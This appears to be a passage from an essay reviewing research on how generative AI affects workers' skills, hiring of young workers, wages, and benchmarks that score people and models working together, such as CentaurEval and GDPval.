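After each task, the German apprentices answered four questions without AI to test how well they understood it. Those who had used ChatGPT did at least as well as the control group, which had nothing to consult, and on several tasks they did better. Shen and Tamkin's control group, by contrast, could search the web. An apprentice who can't start a problem learns little from it, and ChatGPT's answer at least provides something to read. So the German result doesn't show that ChatGPT teaches as well as a manual or a colleague.

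The apprentices also answered the questions immediately after the work, so they could have answered some from memory, as could participants in the Argentine experiment with business problems. The second BCG trial, in which consultants did data science, also found no clear difference in an immediate test.

### Three months with and without AI

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Google supplied the AI tool and the funding. With the tool, lawyers' drafts were better by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most. On day 90, everyone reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't.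 Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and their scores were more spread out.

Firms most need to train their junior lawyers, but only 24 juniors took the test without AI, and seven of those were in the control group. With so few people, the margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors may have gained as much as the seniors, or lost skill. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. Even so, in Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), David Autor told *Fortune* that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence".

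| Who used AI | What the comparison group had | When the test without AI came | Result compared with that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| School students with GPT Base | Usual course materials | Right after practice | 17% lower |
| School students with GPT Tutor | Usual course materials | Right after practice | About the same |
| Programmers new to Trio | Web search and instructions | Right after the work | About 15 points lower |
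| Experienced endoscopists | No separate group, only their own earlier results | Over three months, on days without AI | 6 points lower |
| IT apprentices | No internet | Right after each task | No worse, sometimes better |
| Senior patent lawyers | No AI tool | After 90 days | 0.45 standard deviations higher |
| Junior patent lawyers | No AI tool | After 90 days | No clear difference |

The experienced lawyers improved and the experienced endoscopists apparently got worse, so experience alone doesn't explain these results. A lawyer has to read an AI draft and decide what to change, which is practice at reviewing drafts, while an endoscopist can wait for the software to mark something and so gets less practice at searching.

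What learners asked AI to do seems to matter too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which American undergraduates wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic, then took a test without AI immediately afterwards and another a week later. Students who had access to AI while writing scored higher on both tests, though by less after a week. The gain lasted for those who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them, so an immediate test can miss a difference that appears within days. However, the students chose how to use AI, so the comparison between these two groups has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's.

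People may also score low without AI because they give up, rather than because they lack knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. After working with AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to quit. If impatience causes much of the drop, scores might recover after a few days of working without AI, which researchers could check by repeating the test.

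### When losing unaided skill matters

Doing worse without AI matters at work only if the AI is sometimes unavailable or wrong, if someone needs the skill to supervise it, or if firms still need experts and have to train them from novices.

During outages of the customer-support assistant, agents with long exposure to it still worked faster than they had before they got it. A firm may need to keep only a few people in practice to get through a brief outage. A tool that gives wrong answers without warning is a bigger problem, because users can't tell when to rely on their own skill instead.

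Shen and Tamkin's main concern is that programmers who learn by letting AI write the code may not be able to find its mistakes later. Their AI users did worst on debugging, which is consistent with this, but the quiz covered one unfamiliar library and didn't ask anyone to check AI-written code. The argument is also weaker if another model can check the code, as models increasingly do in code review.

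The need to train experts is the strongest reason to care what users can do without the model, because it applies even if the tool never fails. In one version of the theoretical model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, workers gain skill faster when they put in more effort, and lose it at a steady rate. They choose their effort based only on current output. AI reduces the effort they need, so fewer of them become skilled.

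Suppose a skilled worker produces 10 units a day, an unskilled worker produces 4, and three quarters of the staff are skilled. Average output is 8.5. AI raises the two figures to 11 and 6, and the average immediately rises to 9.75. If workers then put in less effort and the skilled share gradually falls to one quarter as a result, the average drops to 7.25, which is lower than before AI. Average output stays above its original level only if more than half of the staff remain skilled.

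AI substitutes for skill in this example because it shrinks the gap between the workers from 6 to 5, but losing the skill would still reduce a worker's output by 5. If AI let both workers produce 11, the firm could replace all its skilled workers with less skilled ones without losing output. A firm therefore needs to know how much skill adds when people have the model as well as how much they lose without it.

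### Whether unaided skill is the right target

The main objection to withdrawal tests is that they may measure skills nobody needs any more. Few employers would judge an accountant on arithmetic done without a spreadsheet. The apprentices in the control group worked under exam conditions, but a qualified IT worker will normally have both the internet and AI. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a study of software teams, suggests that expertise may shift towards designing systems, interpreting the context and deciding when to intervene. A programmer who gets better at those things may become more valuable, even while forgetting the syntax of a command.

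This is a good objection to testing everything without AI, and the better studies partly allow for it. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because people can easily correct syntax with AI or a web search. Autor and colleagues had lawyers correct a draft, as they would with a draft from AI.

But the objection doesn't show that people can learn to supervise work they have never done. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* itself raises the question of how less experienced developers would acquire the new expertise. Developers used to learn by writing a lot of code and fixing what broke, tasks that junior staff now hand to AI.

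Researchers could test this directly by giving people AI output with planted mistakes and counting how many they catch. They would compare people who learned the job with AI to people who learned it without, after a year or more rather than an hour. If both groups caught the same number, a lower score on an unaided writing test would matter much less.

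## Usage records, hiring and wages

In the trials described so far, the researchers chose the task and the workers already had the job. Support agents answered the same kinds of questions with or without an AI assistant. Such a trial can measure how much an agent's experience adds to output, but not what the firm does next, such as whether it replaces the next agent who quits. A skill can lose value in the job market if firms stop hiring people who have it, even if it matters as much as ever to the work. To study this, researchers use records of AI use, payroll data and job advertisements.

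### What a trial with a fixed task leaves out

Lichtinger, an economist at Harvard, accepts in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers on the same task, but thinks people go too far when they conclude that AI will reduce inequality.

A trial that gives everyone the same task may not show who benefits from AI at work, partly because people in the same profession do different tasks. At a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos, while a partner manages clients and develops legal strategy. If a trial asks both to write the same memo, the associate may gain more from AI. But writing memos is the associate's job at the firm, so the associate also has more to lose if AI can write them. Tasks also differ between occupations. If AI speeds up well-paid office work and barely affects low-paid service work, pay gaps between occupations could widen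 even while those within each office narrow.

The trials also measure only people who are using a tool, so they don't count jobs that firms cut or never create because AI can do the work. Lichtinger thinks these missing jobs may be AI's largest effect on inequality.

If AI lowers the expertise that an occupation requires, more people can enter it, and the extra competition holds down the pay of those already there. This favours equality, but a trial with existing staff can't measure it. The second BCG trial, in which consultants did data scientists' work, came closer than most, but nobody in it changed jobs.

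These limits apply to trials that assign AI to individuals. Researchers could instead give a model to randomly chosen firms and record whom those firms hire over the next two years. But it would be hard to find firms willing to go without AI for that long, just as METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without it. The evidence on hiring therefore comes from comparing groups that differ in more than their use of AI.

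### Delegating to Claude or working with it

The best-known usage records are in the Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic has published since early 2025. Software sorts samples of conversations with its model, Claude, by the work task they concern and by how the user and Claude interact. There are five types of interaction, in two groups:

| Group | Type | What the user does |
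|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then sends back corrections |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude |
| Augmentation | Validation | Asks for feedback on the user's own work |
| Augmentation | Learning | Asks for explanations |

The first Index paper, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, classified 57 percent of conversations as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that the share of directive conversations, in which users delegate tasks, had risen from 27 to 39 percent. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, augmentation then recovered to 52 percent of conversations on the Claude.ai website in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026.

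People on the website divide about equally between the two styles, with no steady trend. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, however, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that automated use dominated. Two months later, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the automated share of this business traffic had fallen sharply. The fall may be due more to how tasks are counted than to how businesses use Claude, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, splits each job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one as a separate task.

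The automation and augmentation labels don't measure the effect on skill. A senior lawyer might tell Claude to format 40 citations and use the hour saved to work on the argument of the case. The Index would count this as automation, although the lawyer gains time for the work where experience matters most. A junior lawyer might go back and forth with Claude for an hour and produce a contract as good as the senior's. That would count as augmentation, although the model has substituted for the senior's drafting skill. Most users of the customer-support assistant also worked alongside it, yet it reduced the value of experience.

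Users' own reports don't match the labels either. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Fifty-seven percent felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, and people who delegated more were more likely to feel this way. We might expect the opposite if automation in the Index meant that a model was replacing the user's skill. Sixty-eight percent said they were learning more with AI, and this share was about the same at all levels of delegation.

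These are opinions from an unrepresentative group. About 30 percent of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills can erode while they report learning more, and the withdrawal tests also suggest this.

### What chat records get wrong about jobs

Researchers also use chat records to estimate which occupations use AI most. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues tested these estimates against a national survey of American workers. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which ones AI helped with.

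The survey and the records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot differed widely on which tasks people use AI for, with a correlation below 0.4 between any two of these four sources. Bick and colleagues think the main problem is that the software that assigns chats to tasks has the text of a chat but usually not the user's occupation. A lawyer revising a brief and a scientist revising a paper both look like people editing a document. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat records and 22 percent in the survey.

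Assigning a chat to the wrong occupation matters for measuring skill because the same activity can require different expertise in different jobs. If software classifies a lawyer's chat as an editor's work, editors look more affected by AI than they are, and lawyers look less affected. The survey is an imperfect standard because it relies on people's memories and counts users rather than how much they use AI, but it does ask people directly what their job is.

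Bick and colleagues also found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI. An occupation's average therefore mixes users and non-users who do very similar work, and a study that compares only occupations can't separate them.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most prominent evidence on hiring in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the American payroll company ADP. They follow the same set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could speed up. A task counts fully if a model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software.

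They found no sign of widespread job losses. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Workers aged 35 to 49 had no comparable shortfall, and their employment in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent.

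Firms mainly hired fewer young people for these jobs, and the rate at which young people left didn't rise. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs. But the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up more of the pay in exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Economic Index to distinguish occupations where people mostly delegate to Claude (automated use) from those where they mostly work with it (augmented use). Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automated use. Augmented use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and a small positive one with employment among workers over 40.

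The researchers call augmented use "complementary", but that label describes how people chat with Claude, and the software may have assigned some of those chats to the wrong occupation. I read this result only as evidence that firms hire fewer young people where users hand whole tasks to Claude.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the main result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set out several themselves and describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect:

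- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After an adjustment for the share of graduates, the gap was 9 points and only borderline significant. This might be too much adjustment, because AI could be affecting these jobs precisely by doing what people learn at university.
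- Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then declined. By November 2022 they were back to about their earlier position, and the decline continued for more than three years, so the end of the boom explains only part of it.
- The gap is much smaller in a national survey. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records and 2 points in the American Community Survey, where it could have been zero.

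The last problem seems the most serious, because it may mean that ADP's clients aren't typical. But the national figures end in 2024, and the gap in the ADP records has widened since then.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and earlier recessions. They measured how far young people's employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries, then subtracted the same figure for older workers. Government records through 2025 show a relative decline of about 16 percent. The same calculation for the downturns that began in 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI, gives declines of about 15 and 18 percent.

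Firms may simply hire fewer young people for work exposed to AI whenever they become cautious. In the earlier downturns, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but this time their employment appears to have held up. Meng and Chen conclude from their data that they can neither attribute the recent decline to AI nor rule AI out as a cause.

Studies of job advertisements also conflict. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, with no such fall in mechanical engineering. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes an analysis by Iscenko and Millet in which junior and senior vacancies in occupations highly exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, before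 ChatGPT's release.

### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

If AI is reducing the hiring of young people, firms that use it should cut that hiring more than firms that don't. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) tests this with online résumés and job advertisements from about 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up fewer than 4 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

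Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had no such break. The main change at adopters was that they hired fewer juniors, though fewer juniors also left. The result held after adjusting for anything that affected junior staff across a whole industry in a given quarter.

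The decline began in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much with the models available. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back on hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, though the researchers couldn't test this directly. If so, the decline partly reflects managers' expectations about AI, and firms may reverse it if those expectations were wrong.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), published by Denmark's central bank in September, found that employment declined at firms using AI relative to non-users, based on a better measure of adoption. It linked firms' answers about AI use in Denmark's official survey to monthly records of every wage payment in the country. The researchers estimated the path each firm's employment was on in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far it departed from that path. Firms that first reported using AI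 in 2023 fell about 6 percent further below their path than non-users after two years, and about 11 percent further by late 2025.

The decline came entirely from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, where employment was about 15 percent lower. Large adopters kept total employment on trend but moved jobs out of exposed occupations. Across all adopters, employment was 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Firms mostly adjusted by hiring less, and wages didn't respond.

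Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, since a firm might adopt AI as part of a plan to grow more slowly. Another weakness is that the projections are based on two unusual years after the pandemic. Adopters and non-users followed their estimated paths closely before 2023, but this is a weak check because the researchers had fitted the paths to those same years. The total effect on the country is small so far because the shrinking adopters employ few people.

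The strongest evidence of no effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The surveys covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and accounting. Chatbots had no measurable effect on users' earnings or hours up to December 2024, even among daily users, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2 percent.

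Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment declined in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't cut young staff more than other workplaces did, which is evidence against AI being the cause.

The two Danish papers are hard to reconcile. Part of the difference may be timing, because the effect in the central bank's data almost doubled in 2025, after Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. But the gap in the central bank's data was already about 6 percent by the end of 2024. The papers also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots, which by then was common, while the central bank picked out the firms that adopted AI early. The central bank's result also comes mostly from small firms. Applying both measures of adoption to the same firms would be a good way to settle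 the question.

All of these comparisons could miss an effect that reaches every firm. If employers without AI also stop hiring juniors because they expect to need fewer, comparing them with adopters would show no effect, even though AI had reduced hiring everywhere.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company by its own employees, found that staff wrote more code and closed more sales each as they took up AI agents. By August 2026 the agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Over roughly the same period, juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of the company's technical hires, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Hiring managers increasingly looked for judgment and autonomy over technical knowledge. An AI company is hardly typical, but Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews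 at 58 companies that use Claude, describes the same combination of few layoffs and less hiring.

### Why buyers matter

Even with a perfect estimate of how much a model raises output, we couldn't predict how many workers firms will want, because that also depends on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper.

Suppose customers buy 1,000 pages of translation a day at $50 a page, and each translator does 5 pages a day, so the work takes 200 translators. AI then doubles each translator's output to 10 pages, and competition halves the price to $25.

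| How customers respond to the lower price | Pages bought | Translators needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| They buy slightly more | 1,200 | 120 | −40% |
| They buy twice as much | 2,000 | 200 | none |
| They buy three times as much | 3,000 | 300 | +50% |

AI helps every translator equally in all three cases. The number of translators rises only if customers more than double the amount of translation they buy. In this example, that means they spend more on translation in total, which economists call elastic demand.

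Demand for workers can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that ten years earlier Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Hospitals now use hundreds of AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in higher demand, partly because the population is ageing. Reading scans is also only one of their tasks. They compare the results with the patient's history, explain them to others and sign the reports.

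Suppose an expert translator translates 8 pages a day alone and 12 with AI, while a novice translates 4 alone and 9 with AI. Both are paid by the page.

| | Pay a day without AI, at $50 a page | Pay with AI if the price falls to $40 | Pay with AI if the price falls to $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $400 | $480 | $300 |
| Novice | $200 | $360 | $225 |
| Expert's pay relative to novice's | 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.33 times |

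A trial that measures pages could correctly predict that the expert's advantage will shrink from 2 times to 1.33 times, but not whether the expert will earn more or less, because that depends on the price. AI can therefore substitute for expertise and still raise experts' earnings.

### Expertise, entry barriers and simplification

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson add that the effect on pay depends on which of a job's tasks AI takes over. According to *AI and jobs*, they argue that expertise makes workers productive and also keeps other people out of the occupation.

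A bookkeeper might spend half the day typing in receipts and the other half tracing errors in the accounts, which takes years to learn. If AI does the typing, only the expert work remains. Fewer people can do the job, so pay should rise, though firms may employ fewer bookkeepers. If AI traces the errors and the bookkeeper still types in receipts, almost anyone can do the job, so employment may grow but pay should fall. A measure of exposure that counts tasks would give the same number in both cases, because AI has taken over half of the job.

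Pay has barely changed in studies of firms and of jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the effects of AI complementing and replacing workers' skills may be cancelling out, or that wages are slow to adjust, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Average pay can also hide changes within occupations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the premium for schooling fell slightly in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

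In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) built a model of the whole economy in which AI raises productivity in an occupation, which pushes wages up, and also lets more people into it, which pushes wages down. They call this a "productivity–scarcity race". They predict that productivity gains will widen pay gaps, because the gains are larger in occupations that need more expertise, while lower entry barriers will narrow the gaps. The overall effect on inequality depends on which is stronger.

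Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt are more confident that AI will narrow pay gaps. They distinguish automation, where AI does a task in a person's place, from simplification, where a person still does the task but needs less skill. According to a summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, their model predicts that AI will raise all workers' wages, with lower-skilled workers earning at least 15 to 45 percent more over a lifetime because they can move into better-paid jobs. It also predicts that skills will become less valuable overall and that fewer people will study for advanced degrees. Similarly, in the translation example, when the price falls only to $40, the expert earns more but has a smaller advantage over the novice.

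These are predictions from a model, and there is only limited evidence that people are moving into better jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and tended to move into better-paid ones. The earnings of those who did so grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to raise the average, and people who change jobs might have done well anyway. The predictions also require firms to hire the people who have newly become able to do the work, and the American data on hiring of young workers are discouraging.

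### Do the trials match the job data?

Most of the American job data show fewer jobs for young people and steady employment for older ones, although the trials gave reason to expect that firms would hire more novices. If a support agent with two months' experience and an AI assistant can do nearly as well as a veteran, the novice is usually the cheaper choice.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of junior hiring explains how both results can be right. Suppose a firm needs 10 juniors for its routine work. AI takes over a fifth of that work completely, which leaves enough for 8. Those juniors work 25 percent faster with AI, so the firm needs only 6.4. The firm could still end up with more than 10 juniors if it gave them enough work that seniors used to do.

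The trials found that AI speeds up novices the most, which is a reason to expect seniors' work to move to juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found in job advertisements that tasks exposed to AI were disappearing from junior roles at firms that adopted AI, but they found no measurable sign that senior tasks were moving into those roles. In this calculation, if customers don't buy much more, novices gain the most speed from AI and also lose the most jobs.

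Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose another explanation, that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from books and courses, and complements tacit knowledge, which they learn on the job. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Employment of young people has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the difference isn't significant after adjusting for education. The customer-support assistant is a counterexample, because it seems to have passed on tacit habits from the best agents' past conversations. AI may be able to replace tacit knowledge too once a firm has recorded enough of it.

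The trials and the job data don't contradict each other, but they can't confirm each other either, because none of the employment studies measures skill directly. They use age or seniority instead, and a 24-year-old may be an excellent programmer. To test the trials' findings, researchers would need to measure workers' skill and then check whether firms that adopt AI pay less extra for it or hire less selectively. For now, I would trust the trials on how a model changes the work of people who have jobs and the payroll data on who gets hired, though I have real doubt about how much of the recent change is due to AI.

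Any effect on the supply of skilled people will take longer to appear. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that a technology that replaces entry-level work and complements experts is clearly beneficial if the number of experts stays fixed. But juniors become experts partly by working with experts. If firms hire fewer juniors, or good mentors have less use for them, there will eventually be fewer experts for the technology to complement. Payroll records would show steady senior employment at first, and the shortage would appear only when the current seniors retire.

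## Benchmarks that include a human user

Payroll records show how a model affected skilled workers only months or years after its release, and by then its developer has usually replaced it. Some researchers therefore want to include people in benchmarks, to learn what a model does for its users when it comes out. Haupt and Brynjolfsson call such a test a centaur evaluation, a name borrowed from chess. A person and a model solve the tasks together, and testers score the joint result.

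### The case for testing people and models together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson argued at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025 that benchmarks steer research, because developers work on whatever raises their models' scores. Most benchmarks test a model by itself, so a model can score well by doing a person's work without the person. They argue that scoring people and models together would give developers a reason to build models that make people better at their work.

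The worry behind this goes back to Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its written answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argued that AI which imitates people well enough to replace them also weakens their bargaining power, because employers no longer need them. AI that extends what people can do keeps them necessary, so they can insist on a share of the gains. The trap is that people who have lost their bargaining power can do little to change the outcome. Brynjolfsson accepted that both kinds of AI can create wealth, but thought that researchers, executives and governments all had too much incentive to replace people.

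It is plausible that benchmarks steer research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares some models to a school student taught only what will be on the exam. But customers steer developers too. Anthropic reported in January that businesses which build Claude into their own software mostly use it to automate tasks, and a developer that wants their money will work on automation whatever the benchmarks measure. It's hard to know how much difference a new kind of benchmark would make.

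It's less clear that solo benchmarks reward imitation, since a model gets credit for a right answer however it reached it, and more accurate models often help their users more. But solo benchmarks leave out abilities that matter only when there is a user. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty, and notes that most current benchmarks reward confident answers. It also cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that maximizing a model's solo accuracy can make it less useful to a person, because people struggle to predict when a very complex model will be wrong.

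The case for centaur evaluations is weakest where it assumes that joint scores reward augmentation. A model that can do a whole task alone will also score well when paired with a person who does nothing. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people who used ChatGPT got the same grades as ChatGPT's own answers. A joint benchmark built from those writing tasks would have given ChatGPT a high score for replacing their writing. So the effect of a centaur evaluation on developers depends on which tasks it includes and how testers turn the results into a ranking.

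Another argument for joint tests is that many benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the best ones score near the top, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out. But this will happen to a joint benchmark too if the models can do all of its tasks alone.

### Choosing the person, the interface and the score

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, designers of a centaur evaluation, which tests a person and a model working as a team, have to decide who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the team. The scoring rules can include limits on the person's time and on the number of tokens (chunks of text a model reads and writes). Testers can also publish transcripts so others can see where a team went wrong or copy the habits of a good one.

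If each developer brings its own participants, a ranking will partly measure who hired the best users. Giving every developer the same pool of online workers is fairer, but those workers may know little about the subject, like the online participants who did badly on graduate-level science questions in Xu and colleagues' study.

A benchmark that tests only one interface can miss important effects, because the same model can help or hurt depending on how people use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chen and Chan, who compared people using a language model as a "ghostwriter" that produced most of the text with people using it as a "sounding board" that commented on their own drafts. The sounding board brought non-experts closer to the experts' quality, while the ghostwriter made experts' work worse because they stuck too closely to its text.

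Testers can let people work with models on an existing benchmark, which is cheap, or write new tasks, which can be closer to real work. The lab suggests running such tests on crowd-work platforms, in public competitions between teams of people and models, and in products already in use, where a company can compare two models on live work. The lab lists its own centaur evaluations as still in preparation, but other researchers have already built one for programming.

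### CentaurEval

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 templates for the programming tasks in *CentaurEval*, covering software engineering, machine learning and data science at three levels of difficulty. They designed each one so that neither a model nor a person would do well alone. They made the tasks hard for a model by leaving requirements vague, putting some of the information in diagrams, or adding old code with little documentation, and hard for a person by adding tedious code and unfamiliar algorithms.

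Luo and colleagues recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used AI for coding. Each participant did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, which by then could work as an agent, with up to an hour for each task. They also ran Copilot on 450 tasks made from the same templates, once with no person and once with a researcher who stepped in only for procedural failures and gave no hints. The model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

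| Who did the task | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.7% (3 of 450) | 0.2% to 1.9% |
| Model, with a researcher fixing procedural failures | 2.9% (13 of 450) | 1.7% to 4.9% |
| Person alone | 18.9% (17 of 90) | 12% to 28% |
| Person and model | 31.1% (28 of 90) | 23% to 41% |

The person alone did better than the model alone, so the joint gain and the uplift are both 12 points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but it comes from only 11 more passes. The pass rate rose from 37 to 43 percent on easy tasks and from 7 to 23 percent on hard ones. Luo and colleagues describe the pairs' results as stable across levels of difficulty, but the pairs passed hard tasks at only about half the rate of easy ones.

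The researcher who dealt only with procedural failures is useful because, without that arm, a model stopped by a technical glitch would look as if it needed a person's judgment. Here the glitches explain little, and the participants supplied most of what the model lacked. The model also helped the participants, about half of whom said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that it proposed. It therefore sometimes had a good idea but couldn't carry it through alone.

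### A joint gain that was partly built in

Luo and colleagues kept a template only if models nearly always failed it. They first tried a widely used model on 20 tasks from each template and rejected the template if the model passed more than one. They then tried several of the best coding models on 10 tasks each and rejected the template if any of them passed more than one. The near-zero scores for models working alone are therefore mostly a result of this selection, though Luo and colleagues present them as evidence that models can't do this kind of reasoning.

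The selection also makes a joint gain much easier to achieve. If the model alone scores about zero, the pair only has to beat the person, and Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to be slow to do by hand. CentaurEval shows that there are programming tasks on which a person and a 2025 model do better together than either does alone. Because its tasks were selected, it can't show how common such tasks are, just as BCG's brand case couldn't show how often GPT-4 misleads consultants.

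A stronger model could help people more and still shrink the joint gain. If a new model passed 40 percent of the tasks alone and 45 percent with a person, the uplift would rise from 12 points to 26, because people alone still pass 19 percent. But the joint gain would fall from 12 points to 5.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and say that this lets CentaurEval track how the set of tasks that need a person changes. This works if the tasks stay the same. But if researchers replace each template once a model can solve it, the model's solo score will stay near zero by design, and the benchmark will keep showing that people are needed however good models get.

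The share of other work that AI can do alone has been growing fast. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects, such as 3D designs and videos, from start to finish. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026.

### Solo tests on real work

Some benchmarks test a model alone on tasks from real jobs and then estimate what the results mean for a person. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the economy. Professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported that models worked roughly 100 times faster than the experts, but that figure excludes the time someone needs to check the work.

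The GDPval paper therefore also estimates the time saved if an expert tries the model first. In the simplest version, the expert reviews the model's work and does the job from scratch if it isn't good enough. Say the job takes the expert H hours, the review takes R hours, and the model's work is good enough in a fraction w of cases. The model's own working time is small enough to ignore, so the expected time is

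R + (1 − w)H.

The expert saves time only if the model's success rate, w, is greater than R/H, the review time divided by the time the job takes the expert alone. For a 7-hour job with a 1.5-hour review, a model that succeeds 40 percent of the time cuts the expected time to 5.7 hours, a saving of 19 percent. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time raises the expected time slightly, to 7.1 hours.

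This is more realistic than comparing speeds, but it is still a calculation from a solo score. It assumes the expert always recognises bad work, which the BCG consultants didn't, so it could overstate the benefit. It also assumes the expert discards a nearly correct draft instead of fixing it, so it could understate the benefit. An experiment in which experts used the model would show which error is larger.

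The choice of jobs also affects the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and cybersecurity. These fields make sense for tracking the best models, but the results may not apply to most workers.

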